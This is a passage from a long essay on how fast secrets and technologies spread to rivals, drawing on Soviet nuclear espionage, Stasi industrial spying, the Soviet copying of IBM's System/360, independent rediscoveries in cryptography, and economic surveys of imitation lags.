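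The first release of the Smyth Report included a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of the reaction absorb neutrons and slow or stop the reaction. Groves's office had meant to keep this secret and cut the sentence from the second release. Within a few months the Soviets had compared the two versions sentence by sentence, and the deletion showed them that the problem was important.

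Flerov noticed that physicists' names had disappeared from American journals, which was a similar giveaway. Ord says the Soviets spotted this in 1940, but Flerov's letter to Stalin dates from April 1942. The later date is more plausible, since American physicists were still publishing on neptunium in 1940.

Before the war interrupted their work, Soviet physicists had also learned a lot from published research. Peierls published a method for calculating how much uranium would sustain an explosive chain reaction. Khariton and his colleague Yakov Zeldovich used it to work out that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235. The M.A.U.D. Committee reached the same figure in July 1941. The German invasion kept the Soviet result from being published. The result seems not to have persuaded many people, since the British report surprised Kurchatov a year later.

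Rivals sometimes reach the same idea without a leak, once the science behind it is known. Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it quiet, and only one other person, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau, is known to have had the idea in the next six years. Then news of nuclear fission broke in January 1939, and Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all realised independently, within about a week of each other, that a chain reaction might be possible. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish, but Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused to hold back its results, and its articles in *Nature* that spring ended any hope of containing the idea.

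The Soviets got some help by asking the United States, which was sending them supplies as a wartime ally. They officially requested reactor materials, including a kilogram of purified uranium. The Americans granted the requests but deliberately sent impure uranium.

### What the Americans expected

For most of the four years after Hiroshima, American officials didn't know how much the Soviets had stolen. Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that Groves's security forces listened to telephone calls and read the mail but caught no spies at Los Alamos. Many Western politicians and officers also thought Soviet science was backward and expected a Soviet bomb to take many years. Peierls recalled that scientists who had met their Soviet colleagues before the purges of the late 1930s knew better.

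The CIA's most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, according to MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a history article from a company that sells flights in fighter jets. That date implied a lag of about eight years, almost twice the actual one.

Spying accounts for only part of that error. If it saved the Soviets one to two years, they would otherwise have tested a bomb between August 1950 and August 1951, still about two to three years before the CIA's date. Part of the rest may have come from overconfidence about uranium. Groves claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90 percent of the world's supplies of uranium and thorium. But uranium is common in low-grade ore, and the Soviets found plenty once they looked for it.

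### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms, usually forms of hydrogen, and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Many Americans believed that Fuchs had given this secret away too. He had attended a conference at Los Alamos in April 1946 on the design that Edward Teller favoured, and he passed information about the design to the Soviets in 1948. Moscow may also have had another source. In 1947 a Soviet agent asked Fuchs about "the tritium bomb", and the wording surprised him so much that he suspected somebody else was giving the Soviets information.

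Teller's early design, the "classical Super", was a long cylinder of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. An atomic bomb would heat one end until it began to fuse, and the reaction would then spread along the cylinder. In 1950 Stanislaw Ulam and others at Los Alamos calculated that neither step would work. Lighting the deuterium would take huge amounts of tritium, another form of hydrogen. A reactor that made one kilogram of tritium could have made about 70 kilograms of plutonium instead, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs. Even if the fuel lit, it would lose heat faster than the reaction could replace it.

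Ulam and Teller found the solution in early 1951. Radiation from an atomic bomb could compress the fuel before it burned, and dense fuel holds its heat much better. Fuchs had left Los Alamos in June 1946 and was in a British prison by 1951, so he could not have passed on this idea. Hans Bethe, who had led the theory division at Los Alamos, wrote in a secret 1952 history that the Soviets would only have wasted their effort if they had followed Fuchs's information. Hirsch and Mathews (1990) used that history in *The H-Bomb* to attack the popular belief that Fuchs had given the Soviets the hydrogen bomb.

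The Soviets unintentionally tested how useful the stolen design was. In 1948 they set up two groups to study a hydrogen bomb. Zeldovich's group received the intelligence from Fuchs. The other, under Igor Tamm, did not, though Peierls says it was asked to check the first group's calculations and so must have known something of the design. Andrei Sakharov, in Tamm's group, came up with the "layer cake", which alternated layers of fusion fuel with the material of an ordinary atomic bomb. The Soviets tested one in August 1953, with a yield of about 400 kilotons. Unlike the Ulam–Teller design, it could not be scaled up indefinitely, and it got most of its energy from fission.

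In November 1955 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used radiation to compress the fuel, with a yield of 1.6 megatons. The United States had tested its first such bomb, called Mike, on 1 November 1952, so the lag was about three years. Counting the earlier Soviet "layer cake" bomb instead would reduce the lag to nine months, but that bomb was not equivalent to Mike.

Historians have disagreed about whether the Soviets got the idea of compression from the fallout of the Mike test. Hirsch and Mathews argued that they could have. Highly compressed fuel produces an intense burst of neutrons, and heavy atoms that absorb many of them turn into unusual isotopes. American scientists discovered two new elements, einsteinium and fermium, in the debris from Mike. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that a competent group could have inferred the compression and would then have needed about three years to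 build a bomb. In his 1952 history, he had described the American discovery as a series of accidents that the Soviets were very unlikely to repeat.

Vannevar Bush and Oppenheimer had worried about the fallout before the test, and Bush had urged the government to postpone it. Bush knew what debris could reveal because he had led the panel that reviewed samples from the first Soviet atomic test. Those samples had shown the bomb's type and much about how the Soviets had made it.

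Soviet documents that came out later suggest otherwise. After the Mike test, officials told the new Soviet prime minister only that the Americans had probably tested a thermonuclear device, and that they did not know how powerful it was. By the spring of 1954 Soviet aircraft were collecting debris, and the Soviets could tell that the American tests in the Pacific were thermonuclear, but according to Holloway they did not work out the design from the samples. He cites a November 1955 letter to the Soviet leadership from Kurchatov, Khariton and others, who wanted to test a new principle of implosion. They did not know whether the Americans had thought of it, but guessed that they had from the size of the American explosions.

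Holloway's account is more convincing, because Hirsch and Mathews wrote before the archives opened and acknowledged that they did not know whether the Soviets had used the fallout. On his account, the Soviets rediscovered the design independently, but with some help. The large American explosions showed them that something much better than the layer cake was possible. President Truman's public announcement of the American programme in early 1950 had also helped to start theirs. Soviet physicists had recommended going ahead with a hydrogen bomb in the summer of 1949, and Beria did nothing. After Truman's announcement he immediately asked for draft decrees, and Stalin signed them within about a month.

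The Soviets thus caught up faster on the hydrogen bomb than on the atomic bomb, even though they had a stolen design only for the atomic bomb. By 1952 they had reactors, uranium mines and an experienced weapons laboratory, all of which they had lacked in 1945. The spies had helped to build that base, so the comparison does not prove that stolen designs are useless.

### Britain, France and China

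The other early nuclear powers took longer. The table gives the year of each country's first success, followed in brackets by the number of years it lagged behind the United States. The dates are Ord's, except that the table counts the Soviet hydrogen bomb from 1955.

| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 1945 | 1949 (4) | 1952 (7) | 1960 (15) | 1964 (19) |
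| Hydrogen bomb | 1952 | 1955 (3) | 1957 (5) | 1968 (16) | 1967 (15) |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 (1) | 1968 (9) | 1985 (26) | 1971 (12) |

Britain had better access to the atomic secrets than the Soviet Union because its scientists, including Fuchs, had worked at Los Alamos. Yet it tested its first bomb three years after the Soviets did. Britain's missiles of 1968 were Polaris missiles bought from the United States, so that date is when Britain acquired the weapon, not when it could make one.

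Fallout seems to have helped the British develop the hydrogen bomb. Bethe said the British told him in 1960 that they had got the idea of compression from debris of the 1955 Soviet test, which the Americans had given them to analyze. He thought they then needed about three years, though the British bomb's date of 1957 makes it closer to two. The Americans gave no debris to the French, who took eight years to get from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb. China took only three, which Bethe could not explain.

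## Stolen technology and rediscovered codes in the Cold War, 1955 to 1990

The atomic spies were after a single weapon, but in the decades that followed, the Soviet bloc collected Western technology for whole industries, from polyester to mainframe computers. One of its agencies kept such complete records that economists could estimate what the thefts were worth. In cryptography during the same years, some of the best-kept secrets never leaked, but outsiders discovered them independently.

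### What the Stasi collected

The East German Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, stole technology largely because East German firms could not buy it. Western governments restricted exports to communist countries through a committee called CoCom, and pushed harder for these restrictions after Ronald Reagan took office in 1981. By the end of 1988 the Stasi's science and technology branch had about 260 full-time staff. Its informants in the West were often mid-ranking engineers, and East German state firms could send it lists of what they wanted. The optics company Carl Zeiss Jena had a Stasi office on its premises.

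Each time an informant delivered something, the Stasi entered the date, the source and some keywords in a database, which survived the fall of the regime by luck. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses this database to estimate how much spying narrowed East Germany's productivity gap with West Germany. A working paper of the same title (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) describes the records and method at length and gives a lower estimate.

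The database holds 189,725 items from 2,968 informants. The median informant supplied four items. The most productive, codenamed Froebel, worked at the East German embassy in Washington and delivered 5,344.

The economists matched items to industries by assigning about 55 percent of the 2,000 most common keywords to one or more of 16 sectors. This classified 151,627 items, about four in five. Two thirds of those concerned computers and electronics. As a check, they sorted 1,000 items by hand and trained a program to classify the rest, which gave nearly the same results.

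They then compared the number of items a sector received over three years, relative to its output, with the change in its productivity gap over the next three. Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output a sector gets from a given amount of labour and capital. They controlled for patenting, the initial size of the gap, and lasting differences between sectors. An increase of one standard deviation in the information received narrowed the gap by about 7 percent.

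Glitz and Meyersson tested whether the Stasi had targeted sectors that were going to catch up anyway. One test used only variation from informants already in place by 1970, and another looked at what happened after productive informants stopped reporting. Both gave larger effects than the main estimate. They also checked whether the Stasi's material was associated with West Germany's productivity gap with 18 other Western countries, which never received it. Taken together, those countries showed no effect.

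In 1989 West German industry was 2.89 times as productive as East German industry. The working paper estimates that without spying the ratio would have been about 6 percent higher, or 3.07. The published version more than doubled the estimated effect, finding that East German productivity relative to West German would have been 13.3 percent lower without spying. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) expresses the same result as a gain of about 15 percent in East German productivity from spying, worth roughly €10 billion a year.

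East German productivity was growing by about 1.5 percent a year, so the lower estimate equals about four years of growth and the higher one about nine. The estimate doubled between versions of the same study, which is a reason for some caution. But even the lower figure is far more than the few tens of millions of marks a year that the Stasi's foreign intelligence service said it spent on operations.

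### How fast the benefit faded

The working paper's estimates imply that the benefit of stolen information faded quickly, although the paper does not measure this directly and assumes that the stock of stolen knowledge loses almost none of its value. The benefit faded because sectors that were further behind grew faster. A sector whose productivity was 10 percent higher at the start of a three-year period grew about 5 percentage points less during it, so about half of a one-off gain was gone after three years and three quarters after six. The stolen process might still work, but the sector would have made up much of the difference without it.

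This put a ceiling on what spying could achieve. At the average rate of collection, three years of stolen information raised productivity by about 4 percent (0.027 × 1.52 = 0.041). The total stops growing once each new gain only replaces what has faded:

0.041 ÷ 0.498 = 0.082, or about 8 percent

The working paper's simulation gives almost the same figure, 0.083, before allowing for any effect on East German research. The Stasi had to keep stealing just to hold the country's position. The gains may fade more slowly than estimated, though, because random errors in measuring productivity would also look like gains that disappear.

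From 1980 the Stasi graded much of what it received. The items it rated "very valuable", fewer than 3 percent of those graded, had by far the largest effect. Items in the two middle grades, which made up about 90 percent, had no measurable effect. Items with the lowest grades also seemed to help, so either the graders made mistakes or the data are noisy at this level of detail.

Stolen information also helped more in East German sectors that were closer to their West German counterparts. An item did about 12 times as much good in the closest quarter of cases as in the quarter furthest behind, where the effect could have been zero. Glitz and Meyersson's explanation is that engineers near the frontier could put the information to use. The weaker East German sectors had the same trouble as the Philadelphia mechanics who could not assemble a smuggled spinning mule in 1783.

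### What stealing did to East German research

Spying also seems to have displaced East Germany's own research. A sector filed one fewer patent application over the next three years for roughly every nine extra items it received. Patents are an imperfect guide, since a firm that copies a stolen design has good reason not to apply for one. Still, the simulation suggests that without spying, East Germany would have done more of its own research and made up about a quarter of the loss. In an article that OODA Loop excerpted, Meyersson described spying as "a way to keep up" but not a way to become a world leader.

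Historians have been harsher. According to Gudrais, in *The Seductions of Snooping*, Kristie Macrakis studied the Stasi's files and judged the effort mostly futile as a way to overtake the West. She thinks it worked for products such as polyurethane and the IBM 360 computer, but stopped working when East Germany turned to advanced chips. Zatlin, in *Out of Sight* (2008), follows the career of Gerhardt Ronneberger, one of the country's most capable spies, and doubts that even spectacular thefts of chip technology narrowed the gap with the West.

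The 1-megabit memory chip is the best-known example. In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann, the head of Carl Zeiss Jena, asked the Stasi for documents and samples. Informants delivered manufacturing information in May 1988, a chip in June and the technology for making it in September, so the main deliveries came 18 to 21 months after his request. By then Japanese firms had been mass-producing such chips for about two years. East Germany presented its own sample that September but never mass-produced it.

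The economists and the historians disagree less than it seems, because the thefts were valuable even though East Germany fell further behind. In electronics, the sector the Stasi targeted most, West German productivity rose from 4.8 times the East German level in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989. The ratio would have reached 6.6 without spying, according to the working paper's estimate.

### The Farewell papers

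The Soviet Union ran a larger programme. In 1970 the KGB set up Directorate T to study Western research and development, with an operating arm called Line X to collect it, according to *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024). A few American officials suspected such a programme but had no proof until 1981, when a KGB colonel, Vladimir Vetrov, began working for French intelligence under the codename Farewell. He photographed about 4,000 documents on the programme, according to *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss, 1996), and President Mitterrand told Reagan about him that summer.

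The existence of Line X stayed secret for about 11 years, longer than many of the secrets it stole. The CIA then used the KGB's list of the technology it wanted to feed the KGB faulty designs and components. Fuchs's information on the hydrogen bomb had also misled the Soviets, though unintentionally.

### Copying the IBM 360

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs, and it delivered the first machines in 1965. The Soviet Union and its allies decided to build a compatible family, called Ryad. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* explained that Moscow hoped to save time and money, and to use the large stock of programs already written for IBM's machines.

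The Soviets had their own experience to build on. Goodman, in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, counts the Soviet Union among the handful of countries that had built working electronic computers by the early 1950s. Information about IBM's machines also reached the Soviets quickly, since IBM published manuals and sold the machines widely. In 1966 a Moscow institute wrote a planning report for Ryad that already discussed System/360 and the foreign literature on it, according to computer-museum.ru.

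Accounts differ on when Moscow made the decision. Holland (1974) wrote in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3* that a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had leaked it to the journal almost exactly ten years earlier, which would be within months of IBM's announcement. The official history gives December 1969, when the Soviet Union signed an agreement with its allies. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* puts the first public announcement in 1967.

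Whichever date is right, building the machines took much longer than learning about them. The CIA found Ryad "in serious trouble" and at least three years behind schedule. Factories began producing the first models in about 1972, seven years after IBM first delivered System/360. By then IBM had replaced System/360 with System/370, announced in 1970. A second Ryad generation, modelled on System/370, followed from about 1977, some six years after IBM began delivering that system.

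Davis and Goodman (1978), in *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers*, called the copies backward by Western and Japanese standards but of considerable technological, political and economic importance. The Soviet bloc eventually built more than 15,000 of them.

### Why the copies stayed behind

A country that takes about six years to copy a machine already on the market will stay about six years behind, however many generations it copies. The two generations of Ryad computers fit this pattern. To close the gap, the copying country would have to build faster or get designs while the leader was still working on them, as the Soviets did with the plutonium bomb, or the leader would have to slow down.

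The Soviets could not build faster, partly because they already lagged in computers. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) saw little prospect of them catching up. One reason was that engineers need good computers to design better ones, and Soviet engineers did not have them. Another was that officials restricted access to computers because they worried people would use them against the state, so fewer people learned how they worked.

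More recent evidence also suggests that theft does the most damage where technology changes slowly. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) covers 164 publicly known cases of spying on American firms, most of them to China's benefit. Within five years of a successful theft, the victim's revenue and research spending were about 40 percent lower, while firms that spies had targeted unsuccessfully showed no such fall. Revenue losses were concentrated in industries that spend relatively little on research. In those industries a stolen process stays current longer, so it is worth more to the thief.

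The fall in research spending suggests that theft could also help a rival indirectly, since a leader that cuts its research is easier to catch. East Germany did not get this benefit. It hardly competed with West German firms in the same markets, and its spying had no measurable effect on their productivity. Kao and Tadepalli find no sign that China gained export market share in the industries its spies targeted, though exports are only one way a country could benefit from spying.

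### Public-key cryptography, 1970 to 1977

All these cases began with someone passing on information. In cryptography, governments lost several important secrets even though nobody passed on anything.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and armies and embassies went to great trouble to deliver keys safely. In public-key cryptography, the receiver instead publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps private a second key that unlocks it.

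James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in an internal report in January 1970 that public-key encryption was possible in principle, but he did not know how to build such a system. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had recently joined GCHQ, heard about the problem and solved it, by his own account, in about half an hour. His method relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is very hard.

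In January 1974 his colleague Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper hears everything they send. Each picks a secret number, puts it through a calculation that is hard to reverse, and sends the result. Each then combines the other's result with their own secret number, which gives them both the same key.

GCHQ made no practical use of these ideas at the time and told the public nothing about them until December 1997. Meanwhile, academics in the United States found all three. In 1974 Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, devised a cruder scheme for agreeing on a key. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the general idea and Williamson's method in November 1976. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT wrote up a system, now called RSA, that works in essentially the same way as Cocks's. There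 is no sign that any of them had heard of the British work.

### Differential cryptanalysis, 1974 to 1990

Differential cryptanalysis is a way of breaking ciphers. The attacker gets the cipher to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and looks at how the encrypted versions differ. If some differences turn up more often than they would by chance, the attacker can use them to work out parts of the key.

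An IBM team knew of the technique by 1974, when it was designing the cipher that became the American government's Data Encryption Standard (DES). The National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, also knew of it by then. Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, explained in 1994 that the company had kept quiet after discussions with the agency, because the technique worked against many ciphers and publishing it would have reduced the United States' lead over other countries. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, presented the technique publicly in 1990.

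| Idea | Found in secret | Published independently | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 6 years 10 months |
| Encryption using large primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Agreeing on a key in the open | Williamson, January 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 2 years 10 months |
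| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | About 16 years |

The IBM interval is a minimum, because the NSA may have known of the technique for years before 1974.

DES had been public since 1975, so anyone could study a cipher that its designers had built to resist the attack. IBM did not explain the tables of numbers it contained, and critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them. Biham and Shamir found instead that DES withstood their attack unusually well, and that even small changes to the tables tended to make it weaker. Cryptographers had been able to examine the tables for 15 years, but they could not interpret them until Biham and Shamir discovered the attack independently.

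### How many people are looking

GCHQ kept Britain's invention of public-key cryptography out of public view for almost 28 years, but Britain was the only known holder of the idea for less than seven. Better security would not have lengthened that period, because outside researchers rediscovered the idea independently.

A stolen chip design is of little use without a factory, and the Soviets needed years to build machines that IBM had described in its manuals. Cocks's encryption method, by contrast, fits on about a page, and a competent programmer with a computer can use it. A rival who learns an idea this compact almost has the technology, and a few clever people can work it out themselves. How long it stays exclusive therefore depends mainly on how many such people are working on the problem.

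Suppose outsiders find a certain idea at a steady rate of once per hundred researcher-years. Ten outside researchers will then take ten years on average, and a hundred will take one year.

Secrets seem to last longer when fewer people are working on the same problem. In the early 1970s hardly anyone outside government worked on cryptography, and nearly seven years passed before outsiders rediscovered GCHQ's idea of public keys. After Diffie and Hellman published the problem, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman found a practical system in five months. GCHQ, with only its own staff working on it, had taken almost four years over the same step, from Ellis's report to Cocks's solution.

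Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret longer, perhaps because fewer academics were trying to break ciphers of that type. By the 1990s there were many more. In 1995 the NSA replaced SHA, a standard method for computing digital fingerprints of files, with a slightly altered version, and said only that the original had a flaw. Two French cryptographers, Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux, published an attack on the original in 1998. They also had the advantage of knowing from the NSA's announcement that a flaw existed.

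Like the record of known leaks, these few intervals probably make secrets look shorter-lived than they are, because the table leaves out any technique that no outsider has rediscovered.

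## Surveys of how fast rivals learn and copy, 1981 to today

Most copying between firms is done without spies. A firm sees a rival's product selling well, works out how to make something similar and launches its own version, usually within the law. Nobody had measured how much such copying cost or how long it took until 1981, when Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published their study of 48 new products.

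### What a legal copy costs

The products came from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. The three economists counted all of an imitator's costs, from applied research and a pilot plant to the first marketing, including the cost of designing around any patent. They measured imitation time from the start of the imitator's research to the launch of its product. They compared the imitator's cost and time with the innovator's.

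Mansfield later summarised the results as showing that an imitator needed, on average, about 65 percent of the innovator's money and 70 percent of its time. But for about half of the products, copying cost either less than 40 percent or more than 90 percent as much as the original. For about half, copying took either less than 40 percent as long as the original or longer than the original. Products that were cheap to copy also tended to be quick to copy. In the one case in seven where copying saved no money, the imitator did not get a better product.

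Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, traced much of this variation to three things: the share of the innovator's costs spent on research, whether the product was a drug that needed government approval, and whether it was a new use for a material that another firm had patented. Drug approval matters because an imitator can skip research that the innovator has already done, but still has to satisfy the regulator.

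Patents slowed imitators less than most people assumed. Within four years of launch, rivals had imitated 60 percent of the successful patented products. The firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of copying by a median of 11 percent. The median was about 30 percent for drugs, 10 percent for chemicals, and 7 percent for electronics and machinery. For 6 of 33 products, patents at least doubled the cost. For about half of the innovations, the firms thought patents had delayed the first imitator by less than a few months, but for about 15 percent they estimated a delay of four years or more.

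For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made copying cheaper and faster, because the innovator would have had to disclose some of the essential information it was keeping secret. But firms generally did not expect to prevent imitation. They launched products knowing that copies might appear in a few years, and counted on making a profit anyway.

### When rivals find out

The 1981 study measured how long copying took, but not how quickly the information that made it possible leaked. Mansfield measured that in a separate survey of 100 American firms, published in 1985. Rivals learned the details of a new product or process within about a year, but they generally took 12 to 18 months to learn of the decision to develop it.

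Details appear to leak faster than decisions, even though a decision is a much smaller secret than a design, because firms count the two leaks from different dates. They count the leak of the decision from when they make it, when there may be nothing for rivals to look at. They count the leak of the details from when they have developed the product, which may already be on sale by then. If development takes three years, the details leak about four years after the decision, long after rivals have heard that the project exists.

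Nearly three decades later, a 2014 survey put Mansfield's questions to 423 small and medium-sized firms in Flanders that did research and development and had 46 employees on average. Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen (2021) reported the results in *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System*. Firms that gave a time said that important research decisions had taken 14.9 months on average to reach competitors, which is in the middle of Mansfield's range. Imitations had appeared 19.0 months after launch on average.

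These averages leave out the secrets that held. Only 65 percent of the Flemish firms said that an important research decision had ever leaked, and only 46 percent said that anyone had imitated their products or processes in the past ten years. Of the 82 firms that gave a leak time, 34 put it at under a year. If those 82 were typical of all the firms with leaks, the share of firms that had seen a decision leak within a year was:

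0.65 × (34 ÷ 82) = 0.27, or 27 percent

The same calculation gives 45 percent within 18 months, so most of these small firms either kept their decisions secret for longer than that or never noticed a leak. A typical decision was probably even safer, because a firm counts as having leaked if it lost just one secret out of many.

Losing a secret seems to lead to imitation. Flemish firms that reported a leak were about 17 percentage points more likely to report imitation, after allowing for their size, age, industry, patents and research spending. However, firms that watch their rivals closely might notice more of both, which would produce the same pattern even if leaks did not cause imitation. Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen therefore also estimated the effect using only the differences in leaks predicted by how common leaks were in a firm's industry and how many outside consultants worked on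 its research. This estimate was about 31 points, with a wide margin of error. It depends on the assumption that consultants spread news of a project but do not help anyone copy it in other ways.

### How rivals learn

The most detailed evidence on how companies learn about competitors' technology comes from a survey of research managers that Levin and colleagues ran from Yale in the 1980s. The managers rated how well each method of learning worked on a scale from 1 to 7.

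| Way of learning | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 4.76 | 5.00 |
| Licensing the technology | 4.58 | 4.62 |
| Reverse engineering | 4.07 | 4.83 |
| Publications and technical meetings | 4.07 | 4.07 |
| Hiring the innovator's researchers | 4.02 | 4.08 |
| Patent disclosures | 3.88 | 4.01 |
| Conversations with the innovator's employees | 3.64 | 3.64 |

The managers thought the best way to learn about a rival's technology was to do research themselves. One manager explained that working out what a competitor had done often helped his firm's research in areas where it was not imitating anyone. Mansfield similarly found that countries that spent more on research in an industry were quicker to start making a new product that someone else had invented.

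Hiring a rival's researchers scored near the middle on average, but its score varied more between industries than any other method's. It scored 2.8 or less in the fifth of industries where it worked worst, and at least 5 in the fifth where it worked best.

Conversations ranked last, though engineers talk to competitors a good deal. They meet at conferences and, according to von Hippel's *The Sources of Innovation* (1988), later ask the people they met for help when they need it. In at least one industry, he found them almost uniformly willing to reveal their employers' proprietary know-how to competitors' engineers. Mansfield believed such informal channels were one reason firms found it hard to profit from their inventions. Conversations may have ranked last only because talk alone seldom gives a firm enough information to build a product.

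Levin and colleagues also asked how well firms could protect their advantage. For new products, secrecy scored 3.57, below patents at 4.33 and far below lead time (being first) at 5.41. For new processes, secrecy scored 4.31, above patents but still below lead time at 5.11. A firm can hide a process inside its factory, but once it sells a new product, competitors can buy it too.

American firms with factories abroad made the same distinction. Mansfield asked a group of major chemical companies how they expected to exploit their 1974 research projects overseas in the first five years. They planned to use a foreign subsidiary in 72 percent of cases for entirely new products, but in only 17 percent for entirely new processes. They mostly planned to keep new processes at home and export the resulting products. They thought it was much harder to detect a foreign firm illegally copying a process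 than a product.

Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2018), in *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers*, studied an American law that requires patent applications filed on or after 29 November 2000 to be published 18 months after filing. For inventions that firms try to patent, the law puts an upper limit on how long information takes to reach rivals. This limit did not exist when Mansfield did his survey.

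Researchers disagree about how much rivals learn from patents. Hegde and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Wesley Cohen, of Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues as evidence that patents are inventors' main source of news about rivals' research in some industries. Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen cite the same study as evidence that firms place little value on patent disclosures. In their own data, Flemish firms with more patents per employee reported no more leaks than other firms and significantly less imitation.

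Firms also seem to prefer patents to secrecy when they have the choice. In *Patents and Innovation* (1986), Mansfield studied another random sample of 100 American manufacturers. In pharmaceuticals and chemicals, firms patented over 80 percent of their patentable inventions. Carmakers patented about 60 percent, even though they said they would have developed all their inventions without patents. Much of what firms keep secret is therefore probably know-how they could not have patented.

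### How long a working copy takes

The Yale survey also asked managers how long a firm would need to duplicate a competitor's innovation well enough to have a significant impact on the market. The table shows how many of 129 industries had each median answer.

| What the rival copies | Within a year | 1 to 3 years | Over 3 years | Not possible in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical unpatented product | 85 | 39 | 5 | 0 |
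| Typical unpatented process | 74 | 47 | 7 | 1 |
| Major unpatented product | 25 | 89 | 13 | 2 |
| Major unpatented process | 22 | 84 | 19 | 4 |
| Major patented product | 8 | 64 | 48 | 9 |
| Major patented process | 4 | 72 | 46 | 7 |

Rivals could copy a typical unpatented product within a year in two thirds of industries, but they could copy a major one that fast in only a fifth. Studies of ordinary products therefore probably understate how long rivals take to copy an important advance. Processes took only slightly longer to copy than products, although managers thought them easier to keep secret.

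The managers' cost estimates fit Mansfield's. For a major unpatented product, the most common answer was that copying would cost 51 to 75 percent of what the innovator had spent on research and development. For a major patented product, managers in a third of the industries said that copying would cost more than the innovator had spent or that no one could do it in time. In a few industries, including guided missiles and several kinds of industrial machinery, copying was very expensive with or without a patent. Levin and colleagues attributed this to the products' complexity, which makes them expensive to reverse engineer.

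The survey's figures are noisy because managers in the same industry often disagreed. Their estimates of the cost of copying varied so much that differences between industries were not statistically significant, though differences in the time needed were significant for almost every type of innovation. The survey also covered only firms with publicly traded securities, so it left out most start-ups.

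### Why the measures differ

Other economists have avoided asking managers at all and have tracked citations instead. In *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, Adams, Clemmons and Stephan looked at 230,000 scientific papers that the 200 American firms with the largest research budgets published between 1981 and 1999, and at 640,000 citations to them in other firms' papers. They assumed that the chance of a citation after L years follows a curve that first rises, as more people learn of a paper, and then falls as the paper goes out of date:

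chance of a citation after L years ∝ e^(−aL) × (1 − e^(−bL))

When b is small, the curve peaks at about 1/a years, which is the most common lag. Between firms, this was 3.3 years for papers and 4.8 for patents. The average lag is about twice as long because some citations come very late, so it was six to seven years for papers and nine to ten for patents.

These lags are much longer than Mansfield's one year because they include the time a researcher needs to read a paper, do new work and get it published. When researchers cited papers from their own firm, the most common lag was still 1.8 years, though they could have known about their colleagues' results at once. Only the other 1.5 years or so comes from knowledge passing between firms, and part of that is the wait for the original paper to come out. The lag was only about 10 percent longer when firms cited each other than when they cited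 universities, which suggests that if firms delayed publishing to protect their secrets, the delays were short.

A given science took about twice as long to reach the slowest industries, such as metals and machinery, as to reach the fastest, such as drugs and communications. Industries with larger research programmes picked up new science sooner.

Some measures of the spread of technology have little to do with secrecy. Mansfield found that more than ten years generally passed between the first commercial use of an important new technique and its adoption by all the major American firms in coal, steel, railways or brewing. Firms tended to wait if the technique promised them little profit or needed a large investment.

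| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mansfield, 1985 | Firm decides to develop something | Rivals know of the decision | 12–18 months |
| Mansfield, 1985 | Firm has developed it | Rivals know how it works | About 12 months |
| Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen | Firm makes a research decision | Rivals know of it | 15 months, if it leaks |
| Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen | Firm launches a product | An imitation appears | 19 months, if anyone imitates it |
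| Levin and colleagues | Rival sets out to copy a major product | The copy affects the market | 1–3 years |
| *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* | Firm publishes a paper | Another firm's paper cites it | 3.3 years |
| Mansfield, on older industries | First commercial use | All major firms use the technique | Over 10 years |

Only the Flemish figure of 19 months is strictly a catch-up lag. The other surveys provide results that can be combined into an estimate. Suppose a firm works on a product for 60 months and decides in month 24 to develop it for sale. By Mansfield's average, an imitator needs 70 percent as long, or 42 months.

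If the imitator starts when it hears of the decision, 15 months after the firm makes it, it starts in month 39 and launches in month 81, for a catch-up lag of 21 months. If it waits until it knows in detail how the finished product works, a year after the firm's launch, it starts in month 72 and launches in month 114, for a lag of 54 months.

Mansfield's finding that rivals imitated 60 percent of successful patented products within four years falls between these two results. The Flemish firms' 19 months is close to the shorter result, which would make sense if many imitators start before they can see the finished product. The example also shows that news of the decision can help a rival more than the details can. Here it saves the rival 33 months, because the rival can do its own research while the leader is still working.

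### How far to trust the one-year figure

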